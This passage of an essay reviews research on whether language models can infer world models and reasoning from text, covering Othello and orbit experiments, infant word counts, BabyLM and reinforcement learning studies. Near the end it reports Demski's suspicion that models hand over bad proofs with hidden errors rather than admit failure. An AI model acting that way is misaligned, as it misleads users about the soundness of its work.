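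Vafa and colleagues scored both properties, with 1 as the best possible score. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A transformer that learned the labels without first learning to predict moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore gave the transformer no useful tendency to rely on positions. It did help some other designs. For example, a network called Mamba improved from 0.30 to 0.68 at treating the same position alike, although it got worse at telling different positions apart.

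The networks had recovered enough of the board to find the next move, but often not all of it. Vafa and colleagues trained some of them further to write out the whole board. The boards they wrote often contained mistakes, but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks also tended to treat two different positions alike when the same moves were legal in both.

This doesn't contradict the experiments in which Li and colleagues altered the board, because those tested only whether the board affected the next move. Their probe is also less accurate for whole boards than for single squares. If it gets 1.7 per cent of squares wrong and the mistakes are independent, it gets all 64 right in only about a third of positions. Real mistakes probably cluster, which would raise that share. A transformer can also reread the full list of moves each time it predicts, so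 it doesn't have to work out a disc's colour until that colour matters.

The same thing happened in an even simpler world, where a walker moves along a line of five positions. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays put, but it can't go past either end. After training on ten million tokens, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling positions apart. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were high for lines of two positions and fell as Vafa and colleagues lengthened the line.

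They note that every network's top prediction was legal 100 per cent of the time in this world. But staying put is always legal, so a network could get a perfect score by always predicting it. The loss is more informative. If the walker picks among its legal moves at random, a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each move has an expected loss of about 1.58 bits per move, and one that tracks the position exactly has about 1.40. Tracking the position lowers the loss by less than a fifth of a bit per move, and cruder rules, such as guessing that the walker is at the left end after a run of left moves, can achieve part of that reduction.

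Vafa and colleagues tested whether it matters if a network recovers only part of the world behind its data. They used new questions about Othello, such as which colour has more discs. Networks that scored better on the researchers' measures also learned to answer these questions better. General reasoning requires a network to reuse what it has learned in this way, because it has to work on questions that are not in the training data.

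### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the path of each planet as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these ellipses by gravity, the same force that makes apples fall and causes tides. Vafa and colleagues based their best-known experiment on this history. They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting stars, totalling 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. In solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

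Then they trained it further to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions implied. Newton's law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

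where the m's are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't mention distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all equally meaningless. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the search to Newton's law every time.

One problem with this test is that a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, just as heavy and light stones fall together. The positions may therefore have contained too little information to work out the size of the force, even for a network that had learned Newton's law. But this can't be the whole explanation, because such a network would still predict a force that points at the sun and weakens with the square of the distance.

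A more important problem is that the training data gave the network almost no reason to prefer Newton to Kepler. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other because it is small. Without it, each orbit is an exact ellipse, so fitting ellipses and knowing how quickly planets move along them is enough to predict every position as well as calculating forces would. Newton's law saves no bits here, but it would save some if the simulation included a passing star, or two planets close enough to disturb each other.

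*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues first looked for simpler faults in the original set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. The network starts with no information about which bins are neighbours, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal map, and without reliable distances a network can't calculate a force that depends on them.

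More data helped, and so did fewer bins. In small experiments with one-dimensional waves, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of bins doubled. Liu and colleagues then avoided the problem by feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but this let small errors build up from one prediction to the next until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the network robust to its own errors, and it then predicted orbits better than the versions that used tokens.

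Even so, the network did not find Newton's law while it could see 100 earlier positions. Probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse from it almost perfectly, but they recovered the force less accurately. Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the two latest positions. This is enough for Newton's method, since two positions show how fast the planet is moving and the force shows how that motion will change. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

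$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{r_t}{|r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where the last term is the pull of a sun of mass M. The probe results reversed, as the table shows. Each number is the share of the variation that the best probe could account for.

| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

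Networks given more positions also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Training to predict therefore favoured Kepler's method. The networks learned Newton's method only when Liu and colleagues made Kepler's hard to use.

They present this as good news because they built in a general assumption, that the future depends only on the recent past. This is much weaker than building in the law of gravity, but they chose a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two. Their test was also easier than the original. Each orbit had only one planet, and the sun's mass was the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's current position. They relied on probes and did not check whether the network used the force. They suggest that such a network would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but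 they label this as speculation.

The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on orbits can find a compact description of its data and still miss the deeper one that would apply elsewhere. The description it found, Kepler's ellipses, is correct everywhere in the simulated world and took a great astronomer to discover. The orbit experiments are therefore weak evidence for the claim, sometimes drawn from them, that networks learn only shortcuts.

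### Stating a rule that no document states

Unlike the networks above, which learned only from moves or positions, a language model already trained on a large text corpus can describe a rule in words. In *Connecting the Dots*, which Demski cited in his argument for an inductive closure, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on scattered evidence about something hidden.

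In one task, GPT-3.5 learned about five hidden cities from roughly 5,000 statements about each, which gave distances and directions between the hidden city and known ones. Each hidden city had an invented name, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and no document revealed the real name. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, and the distances contained some random error. When asked for a city's real name, the model gave the right one 56 per cent of the time. When asked to pick out a typical local food from among foods of neighbouring countries, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 57 per cent. It did all this without writing down any reasoning.

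In another task, GPT-3.5 was given inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions, such as "add 14" or "divide by three and round down". It could then write correct code for most of the simple ones and find inputs that would produce a given output, though it did poorly on functions that combined multiplication and addition. It also did well on functions like x + 883, examples of which are probably much rarer in its original corpus. It was less successful at combining two of the functions, scoring only 6 per cent above the baseline when applying one after the other and 20 per cent above it when adding or subtracting them.

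To test whether the model had simply recalled some training examples when asked a question and worked out the answer then, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents directly into the prompt. GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after training on the documents, so it had probably inferred the hidden facts during training. A task with biased coins shows that the models could also combine a lot of weak evidence. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The probabilities the models stated were not very accurate, but they differed enough for the researchers to tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

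Demski took this study as a small sign of concept learning, while Benson-Tilsen thought the models had only labelled concepts they already had. Benson-Tilsen suggested that Demski had skimmed the abstract and believed too much of it. Demski said he had talked to an author instead of reading the paper, and offered to check it if the answer mattered to their disagreement. By the end, Demski suspected they disagreed more about the word "creative" than about the paper.

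The details mostly support Benson-Tilsen. GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris and only needed to work out which familiar city fitted the distances. Similarly, if a learner already has addition and is choosing among whole numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, it needs about 11 bits to identify the 883 in x + 883, and a single example provides them. In both cases the hidden rule was very close to what the model started with, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could reach a rule whose parts it lacks.

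But he also described the models as needing only a few examples of the label in use, which understates what they did. They couldn't have identified Paris from a single statement or a coin from a few tosses. In one task there was no label, and the model saw only groups of three inputs and outputs, each produced by one of two functions, with nothing to indicate which function it was or even that there were two. When asked to pick the functions from a list, it did better than the baseline, though still poorly. It had learned something about a hidden structure with no name, even if it already knew functions like "subtract one".

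This kind of inference helps the argument that general intelligence can be inferred from text, because a corpus never states most of what lies behind it. Treutlein and colleagues are cautious about how far it extends. Their results varied between training runs and depended on the wording of prompts. Their datasets also consisted almost entirely of relevant documents, whereas a real corpus mixes the relevant documents with many others.

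### Why some rules are easier to recover

The break-even calculation explains much of the difference between these results. Suppose an Othello position has 30 empty squares and eight legal moves, one of which is played at random. A predictor that tracks only which squares are empty has a loss of about 4.9 bits on this move, while one that tracks the full board and applies the rules has a loss of three bits. That saves 1.9 bits, and similar savings are available throughout the game. Over 20 million games of up to 60 moves, the savings could come to more than two billion bits, while a program for the rules of Othello might take a few thousand bits.

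Partial knowledge of the board also helps. A network that gets half the discs right can already rule out some illegal moves, so gradient descent has a useful signal from the start of training. Newton's law had neither advantage in the simulated solar systems, because it gave no further benefit once the network had learned about ellipses.

Human text probably lies somewhere between these cases. In the earlier illustration, reasoning saved 0.01 bits per token, while knowing the board in the Othello example saves 190 times as much. So a positive result from a world where almost every token depends on one rule is weak evidence about a corpus where few tokens do. But a corpus is also far more varied than a set of undisturbed elliptical orbits. Predicting it means predicting text about bridges, comets, tides and exam questions, and Newton's law helps with all of them.

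Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 human championship games, not counting those set aside for testing. Its top prediction was illegal 5 per cent of the time, and their best probe got 9.4 per cent of squares wrong. Experts ignore most legal moves, so their games show less of what the rules allow than random games do. There were also far fewer championship games than random ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity.

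The narrower championship data also had an advantage. When Li and colleagues measured which discs affected each prediction, the network trained on random games depended almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal. The one trained on championship games also depended on many others, as we would expect if it was predicting good moves. People's choices depend on more of the situation than the rules do, so a network can predict them better if it represents more of the situation.

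Larger models may help too. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four hidden-structure tasks that both were tested on, although the two may differ in more than size. Size helped much less with the map of the solar system. In Liu and colleagues' small experiments, using more than about eight numbers to describe each token barely improved the map further, while using fewer bins improved it greatly. A larger network can't make up for evidence that is missing from the data or obscured by its format.

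Networks may also produce correct answers from many small rules instead of one general rule. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found such a "bag of heuristics" inside models, one in Othello and the other, by Nikankin and colleagues, in arithmetic. For 47 + 38, one rule might be that a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 8 gives a number ending in 5, and another that a number in the high forties plus one in the high thirties gives something between 80 and 90. Only 85 fits both. Neither rule adds the numbers, but a few hundred rules like these could cover many sums.

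A bag of heuristics and a general procedure can give the same answers on ordinary problems, so researchers look for problems where their answers would differ. They often train a network on short problems and test it on longer ones. In *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which transformers had difficulty with this. They also argue that a fair test must use only basic elements and operations that appeared in the training data, since a network can't be expected to apply an operation it has never seen. Li and colleagues' test with the missing opening meets this condition, because the network had seen every square and every kind of capture in other games.

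Ito and colleagues add that "longer" can mean several things. They represent a calculation as a circuit, whose size is its number of connections and whose depth is the longest chain of steps from an input to the answer. Adding eight numbers always takes seven additions, so the size is the same, but the depth is seven when the numbers are added one at a time and only three when they are combined in pairs, as with the lamp switches. A transformer that fails only when the depth increases may have learned the right rule but have too few layers to apply it. One that fails on new combinations of the same size and depth probably never learned the rule.

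## How much do human learners start with?

Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime, while a person can learn the rules in a few minutes. People are the only undisputed general reasoners, and they usually need much less data than networks do. They may need less because they start with a lot of built-in knowledge, in which case a learner that starts with little more than a preference for short descriptions has much more to learn. Or they may start with almost as little but learn from richer experience.

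### Counting the words

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites research suggesting that children process sentences much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. At that rate, a child would hear about 130 million words by age 13. Someone who read 250 words a minute for four hours a day would get through about 1.3 billion words in 60 years. By comparison, Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 language models on about 36 trillion tokens. That is roughly 27 trillion words if a token averages three quarters of a word.

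| Person | Words | Qwen3's words as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | 50 million | 540,000 |
| Child of 13 | 130 million | about 210,000 |
| Heavy reader, over a lifetime | 1.3 billion | about 21,000 |

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) estimates that modern language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much data as children do. But the models' data also covers law, medicine, programming and many languages, so the ratio doesn't measure how much data it takes to learn to reason.

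The child's total of 130 million words, or about 170 million tokens, limits what words alone could teach. On the assumptions of the break-even calculation, these tokens can supply at most about three million bits of evidence for a reasoning procedure. If the procedure takes more bits than that to describe, the child must get the rest at birth or from experience other than words. The genome can hold up to 6.2 billion bits.

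### Built-in knowledge

Nativists think children are born with a good deal of specific knowledge. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have a few innate systems, which she calls core knowledge, for thinking about objects, agents, number and space. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants saw a doll on a stage. A screen came up to hide it, and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two, which suggests they had expected two.

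Five months is long enough to learn a lot about objects by watching them. Researchers can address this problem by studying newly hatched chicks, because they can control everything a chick sees. Chicks a few days old can also keep track of how many objects have gone behind each of two screens, and they walk to the one hiding more. Evolution can therefore build in some knowledge of this kind. But chicks never learn algebra, so such knowledge isn't enough for general reasoning.

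The best-known nativist argument is about grammar. To turn "The dog is hungry" into a question, a child could follow the rule "move the first 'is' to the front" or "move the 'is' of the main clause to the front". Both give "Is the dog hungry?" The rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the first-"is" rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the rules, yet they learn the main-clause rule. He concluded that they must have innate constraints on which grammars they consider. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

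Simple questions provide no evidence for one rule over the other, so the choice depends on the prior. That prior doesn't necessarily have to be about language. If a child already needs the idea of a clause to make sense of other sentences, the correct rule may take hardly any extra bits to describe.

### Senses and other people

Empiricists think children start with general learning machinery and get most of their knowledge from experience, which includes far more than words. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, one eye would send about 800 trillion bits over five years, assuming 12 waking hours a day. Qwen3's training text comes to about 600 trillion bits, at 17 bits per token. By this crude measure, a five-year-old has received at least as much data as a large language model.

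Most of what the eye sends to the brain is redundant, because one moment usually looks much like the next. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so vision can't be essential to either. But a blind child, unlike a model in pretraining, can still explore by touch, drop a cup to see what happens, and ask questions.

Children must start with something that chimpanzees lack, even if it is only a better way of learning from experience. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes, where the animals saw and handled much of what a child does, but none learned to talk or reason like a child.

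If nativists are right, a learner that has only text has to infer from people's writing what evolution gave the writers. A corpus contains hundreds of thousands of times as many words as a child hears, so it may contain enough evidence for this inference. But people seldom write down what everyone knows from infancy, such as that two dolls behind a screen are still two dolls.

If empiricists are right that humans start with little innate machinery, a learner trained on text has less of it to infer, but it lacks much of the experience that humans learn from. It would have to rely on descriptions of events, such as cups falling and people answering questions. Text contains a great many of these descriptions, which partly makes up for the missing experience.

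### Learning a rule from ten strings

*One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022) tested how far a learner can get with a simplicity prior and no knowledge of language. The test used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. One example contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, always with as many b's as a's.

Their learner considers every program built from a small set of basic operations, such as joining two strings, checking whether they are equal, tossing a coin, and running the program again inside itself. Its prior favours programs that use fewer operations. It learns only from correct strings. It searches for programs by random sampling, giving partial credit to those that get the beginning of a string right. For the language above, it found a program that writes an a and a b, then tosses a coin to decide whether to put another copy of the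 pattern between them.

A few strings can provide a lot of evidence for such a program. A program that chooses a or b at random for each letter needs eight bits to encode the letters of aaaabbbb, while the correct program needs none once the length is given. Ten strings of that length would provide 80 bits of evidence for the correct program over the random one.

The learner succeeded on most of 56 languages, often after fewer than ten strings. In one language, each string was some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. The learner almost mastered this language after about ten examples, while a learner that only memorised strings would have needed around 100,000 to do as well. The learner also learned a simplified English grammar, with adjectives, prepositions and sentences inside sentences, from a few hundred examples.

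The results address two old arguments for innate grammar. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every language in certain broad classes from correct examples alone. If a child adopts too loose a grammar, no correct sentence will contradict it. But Gold allowed the examples to come in the most misleading order possible. Yang and Piantadosi instead assume that they come at random, which makes the absence of a sentence informative. Suppose a strict grammar allows four sentences and a loose one allows those and four more, with all the sentences equally likely under each grammar. Each sentence the child hears has a probability of 1/4 under the strict grammar and 1/8 under the loose one, so it provides one bit of evidence for the strict one. After 20 sentences, the evidence favours the strict grammar by about a million to one.

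Yang and Piantadosi's learner inferred from finitely many sentences that a language has no longest sentence, which is impossible according to the other argument. It learned "any number of a's" more easily than "one, two or three a's", because the unlimited language has a shorter program.

A child who can consider every possible program may need less innate information than a child limited to one grammar. Yang and Piantadosi illustrate this with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library that contains every possible book. The phrase "all possible books" describes the whole library, while a description of one typical book is as long as the book.

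But this kind of learner still has to search all those programs. Yang and Piantadosi's learner could only approximate the rules for English auxiliary verbs, such as "may have been", probably because those rules are complex and its search was limited. It also had difficulty with strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which its basic operations can't express concisely. Goodale and colleagues think the search is far too slow for natural language because it can't use gradient descent.

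Critics objected that the learner acquires "strings, not structures". Piantadosi and Yang (2022) responded in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada* that the learner uses strings to infer a structured process, and that a model without structure couldn't generalise as theirs does. The program for aaabbb supports their reply, because its nested calls pair each a with its b, much as a grammar would.

### Giving a network a better start

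Networks can handle ordinary text, but they need a lot of it. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network the starting advantages of Yang and Piantadosi's learner. They used meta-learning, which trains a network to be a good starting point for more training. In each round, a program generated a formal language, with simpler languages being more likely. McCoy and Griffiths trained a copy of the network on some strings from that language and tested it on others. They then used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's parameters so that the next copy would learn better.

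After 25,000 rounds, the network learned the 56 test languages from small samples about as well as Yang and Piantadosi's learner, on the measure McCoy and Griffiths used. McCoy and Griffiths then trained the network on real English. They concluded that they had transferred the prior into it.

Goodale and colleagues dispute this. They made 5,000 formal languages and meta-trained some networks mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If the networks were absorbing a preference for simplicity, those trained mostly on complex languages should have been worse learners. Both groups did about equally well on new languages, and much better than networks without meta-training.

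Meta-training on just one suitable language could help as much as meta-training on all 5,000. In one such language, every string has equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in order, so learning it requires counting. Languages that a device with a small fixed memory could handle gave no consistent benefit. Goodale and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRUs, a similar network design that can't learn to count in this way, and found no benefit. They concluded that the original networks had gained useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a general preference for simple explanations.

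They did not look inside the networks for a counter, and they tested only formal languages. Networks also have some preference for simplicity before meta-training, so strengthening that preference might make little difference. But the result with a single language is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network copies the prior it trains on.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) found that the networks also generalise less well than the original measure suggested. That measure considered only the 25 most common strings in each language, many of which were probably in the training data. After training on 1,000 strings from the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, the longest of which had 16 a's, the network got a perfect score on this measure. It could tell when a string should end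 for up to 38 a's, but it failed on longer strings. Training on 100,000 strings raised this limit only to 45, while Yang and Piantadosi's program works for any number of a's.

The failure barely raises the network's training loss. Each string has a one in three chance of stopping after every pair, so only about one string in five million has more than 38 a's, and the network had learned to count well enough for the strings it was likely to be trained on. Well and colleagues also found that training it longer on a small sample often made its predictions for new strings worse, which a learner with a real simplicity prior would resist. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after at most 15 passes through the data.

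These experiments suggest that a few useful mechanisms can replace a lot of data, whether or not the learner has a simplicity prior. Evolution might have given people such mechanisms, for example a way to keep track of several things at once. A starting point made of these mechanisms could have a fairly short description and need not include anything specific to language. In *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026), for instance, a network trained only on artificial sequences, never on text, had to infer the structure of natural language from its prompt.

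### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 32 models. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, a grammar test that uses pairs of sentences like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". They did worse than people and the Llama model on tests of language understanding. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, scores were close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give.

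The models also had too little data to learn reliably from examples in a prompt. The report cites earlier work in which the mechanisms for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about 1.9 billion words, more than the heavy reader in the table reads in a lifetime. This gap matters more for general reasoning than the grammar scores do, because applying a new rule learned from a few examples is much closer to what a general reasoner has to do.

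Bazin and colleagues doubt that the models have matched children even in grammar. The best model in their review scored 81 per cent on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million, compared with roughly 90 per cent for individual people. Models did much worse on the constructions used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. On questions like the one about the barking dog, a model with GPT-2's design scored barely above chance, and training on more data, up to the challenge's limit, didn't help.

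The 2025 rules were also generous, allowing models ten passes over the text, while a child hears each conversation once. Models trained on Wikipedia did about as well on BLiMP as those trained on transcripts of conversations with children. Bazin and colleagues think this suggests that models and children learn differently. They conclude that the results neither refute Chomsky's argument nor prove that innate grammar is necessary. Wilcox (2025) and fellow organisers of the challenge were more positive about its first year, arguing that models can learn robust generalisations about language from human-scale data, though not yet in the way people do.

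The 2026 challenge added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes a model that ranked first in this track when it was submitted. Edman and Fraser improved its training data by having a large language model summarise and translate the text. The small model stayed within the word limit, but the large model had almost certainly been trained on vastly more text than any child encounters, so the small model's success is weaker evidence about learning from human-scale data alone.

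### From grammar to reasoning

Demski gave the BabyLM results as his main reason for thinking that poor data efficiency isn't a fundamental flaw of current methods. In the 2025 dialogue, he said that changes to network design and repeated passes over the text had brought models trained on human-scale data up to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. He expected companies to use similar methods as they ran short of new text, and hoped this would also help their models generalise better. He added that larger models usually learn more from the same data, so today's models might be trained on a vast amount of text but be too small to do much more than parrot it.

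Benson-Tilsen replied, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" GPT-2 was far from a general reasoner, so matching it with less data doesn't show that a modern model could be matched the same way. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 7 billion words. Reaching its level with 100 million words would be a 70-fold improvement, which is impressive but small compared with the 210,000-fold gap in data between Qwen3 and a child of 13. Demski's evidence shows that the amount of data a network needs isn't fixed, but it is much weaker evidence that better methods would close the rest of the gap, particularly for reasoning.

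Grammar is an unusually favourable case for a learner with little data. Francis Mollica and Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an adult's knowledge of syntax, the rules for combining words, takes less than 2,000 bits to store. Those rules affect almost every sentence. If knowing them saves even a tenth of a bit per word when encoding text, 100 million words provide 10 million bits of evidence, thousands of times more than it takes to describe the rules. A learner can still get a particular rule wrong if the sentences that reveal it are rare, as in the barking dog example.

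Reasoning probably takes much longer to describe and improves far fewer predictions. At the 0.01 bits per token from the earlier illustration, a 13-year-old's 170 million tokens would supply 1.7 million bits of evidence, about 1/3,600 of the genome figure. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would supply 360 billion bits, about 58 times the genome figure. A model might therefore need thousands of times as much text as a child simply because it has to infer from the text what the child was born with or learned by other means. That would make it a poor learner by Chollet's standard, but it could still learn to reason.

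## Do today's language models reason because they imitated text?

Today's leading language models solve many problems that seem to need reasoning. If developers had trained them only on human writing, this would be strong evidence that general intelligence can be inferred from text. But after pretraining, developers also train them with reinforcement learning on many problems with checkable answers, so it is as hard to tell how much of their ability came from imitation as it was for AlphaGo.

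The ARC-AGI-3 test illustrates the difficulty. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best leading model scored 0.50 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and is the fairest to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps as it plays.

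Finding the rules of an unfamiliar game is close to what general reasoning means, so the September score is good evidence that the whole system has some of it. But people can't have written enough new text in six months to explain much of the rise. Changes in training and design are more likely explanations, though they may have built on something the models first learned from text. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses comes from software outside the model.

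### Dividing the credit

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. This gain alone doesn't establish whether the model learned a new method or used an old one more reliably. If a solution takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, raising the accuracy of each step from 95 to 99 per cent raises the success rate from about 8 to about 61 per cent.

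Researchers try to separate the two explanations with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems, which is also its pass@1. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other four, so its pass@1 rises to 54 per cent. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model's expected score is over 99 per cent and the trained model's is 60 per cent. In this example, training makes the model much more useful but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

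Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained versions did better when each model had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often did better. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. In contrast, training on a stronger model's written solutions did let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

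Some of the base models' successes after many attempts could be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has about a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in some of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a random guess has practically no chance of passing the tests.

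Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct solution. Raising that to an even chance takes about ten bits of evidence, and reinforcement learning can supply them because about one in every 1,000 attempts succeeds and can be rewarded. If the solution needs three separate ideas, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, and only the finished answer earns a reward, the model needs about a billion attempts to produce its first success. Reinforcement learning can teach the model to find much less likely solutions if it is rewarded for each idea separately on easier problems.

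Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported such an extension in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles for over 2,000 steps, much longer than usual. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. Training helped most on the tasks where the starting model had been weakest.

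This is good evidence that long training can do more than make existing answers more reliable. However, the starting model had already learned from solutions generated by R1, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with training on human text alone. A series of failures can't show that an ability is absent, either. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 97 per cent of the time. Whether that model "has" the solution depends partly on the definition, since nobody could use the solution without a way to pick out the correct attempt.

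In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025) studied what makes reinforcement learning work. They used it to train two base models of the same size, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After the same training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the games and Llama about 30 per cent. Before the training, Qwen already checked its work and went back after mistakes, while Llama rarely did either.

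The researchers then showed Llama worked examples that contained these habits, and after reinforcement learning it did about as well as Qwen. It improved just as much when the examples reached wrong answers, so the habits seem to have mattered more than whether the solutions were correct. More pretraining on mathematical text selected and rewritten to contain the habits also helped. This partly answers Benson-Tilsen's complaint that text leaves out the false starts, since a base model can learn to backtrack from text that includes enough backtracking, and later training can strengthen the habit. But another model, Claude, wrote the examples, and knowing when to go back in a number game is much easier than knowing which mathematical idea to abandon.

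Reinforcement learning can improve a model's scores even when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on a set of competition problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The same method did little for Llama models. One reason may be that Qwen's training text included the competition problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues found that a Qwen model could often complete these problems after seeing only the beginning of each.

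To rule out such surprises, researchers have to control everything a model reads. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial problems built from known operations, and varied the pretraining and the reinforcement learning separately. Reinforcement learning extended the models to harder problems, even when models were allowed 128 attempts at each problem (pass@128), but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could reliably solve. Models also could use a method in a new kind of setting only if they had seen that setting at least occasionally in pretraining.

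So imitating text and reinforcement learning both contribute to the models' reasoning. An untrained network choosing at random among 100,000 tokens would have a 1 in $10^{100}$ chance of writing any particular 20-token answer, so it would practically never earn its first reward. In Go, even random play produces a winner, so DeepMind could train AlphaGo Zero only on games against itself, without human examples. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. An untrained model would rarely earn rewards on open-ended problems stated in words, but learning to imitate text first lets it produce some answers that reinforcement learning can reward.

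Later training can also hide what a model learned from text. In the 2025 dialogue, Demski said that when he asked language models to prove something new, they usually produced a plausible argument with a basic error, often by assuming what they were supposed to prove. Newer versions made the same kind of error, but it was harder to spot. Demski suspected that the models had learned what a valid step looks like, but that developers had trained them so strongly to give people what they ask for that they produced a bad proof rather than admit failure. If he was right, we can infer very little about the corpus from some of the reasoning failures in released models.

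### Models whose text stops in 1913 or 1930

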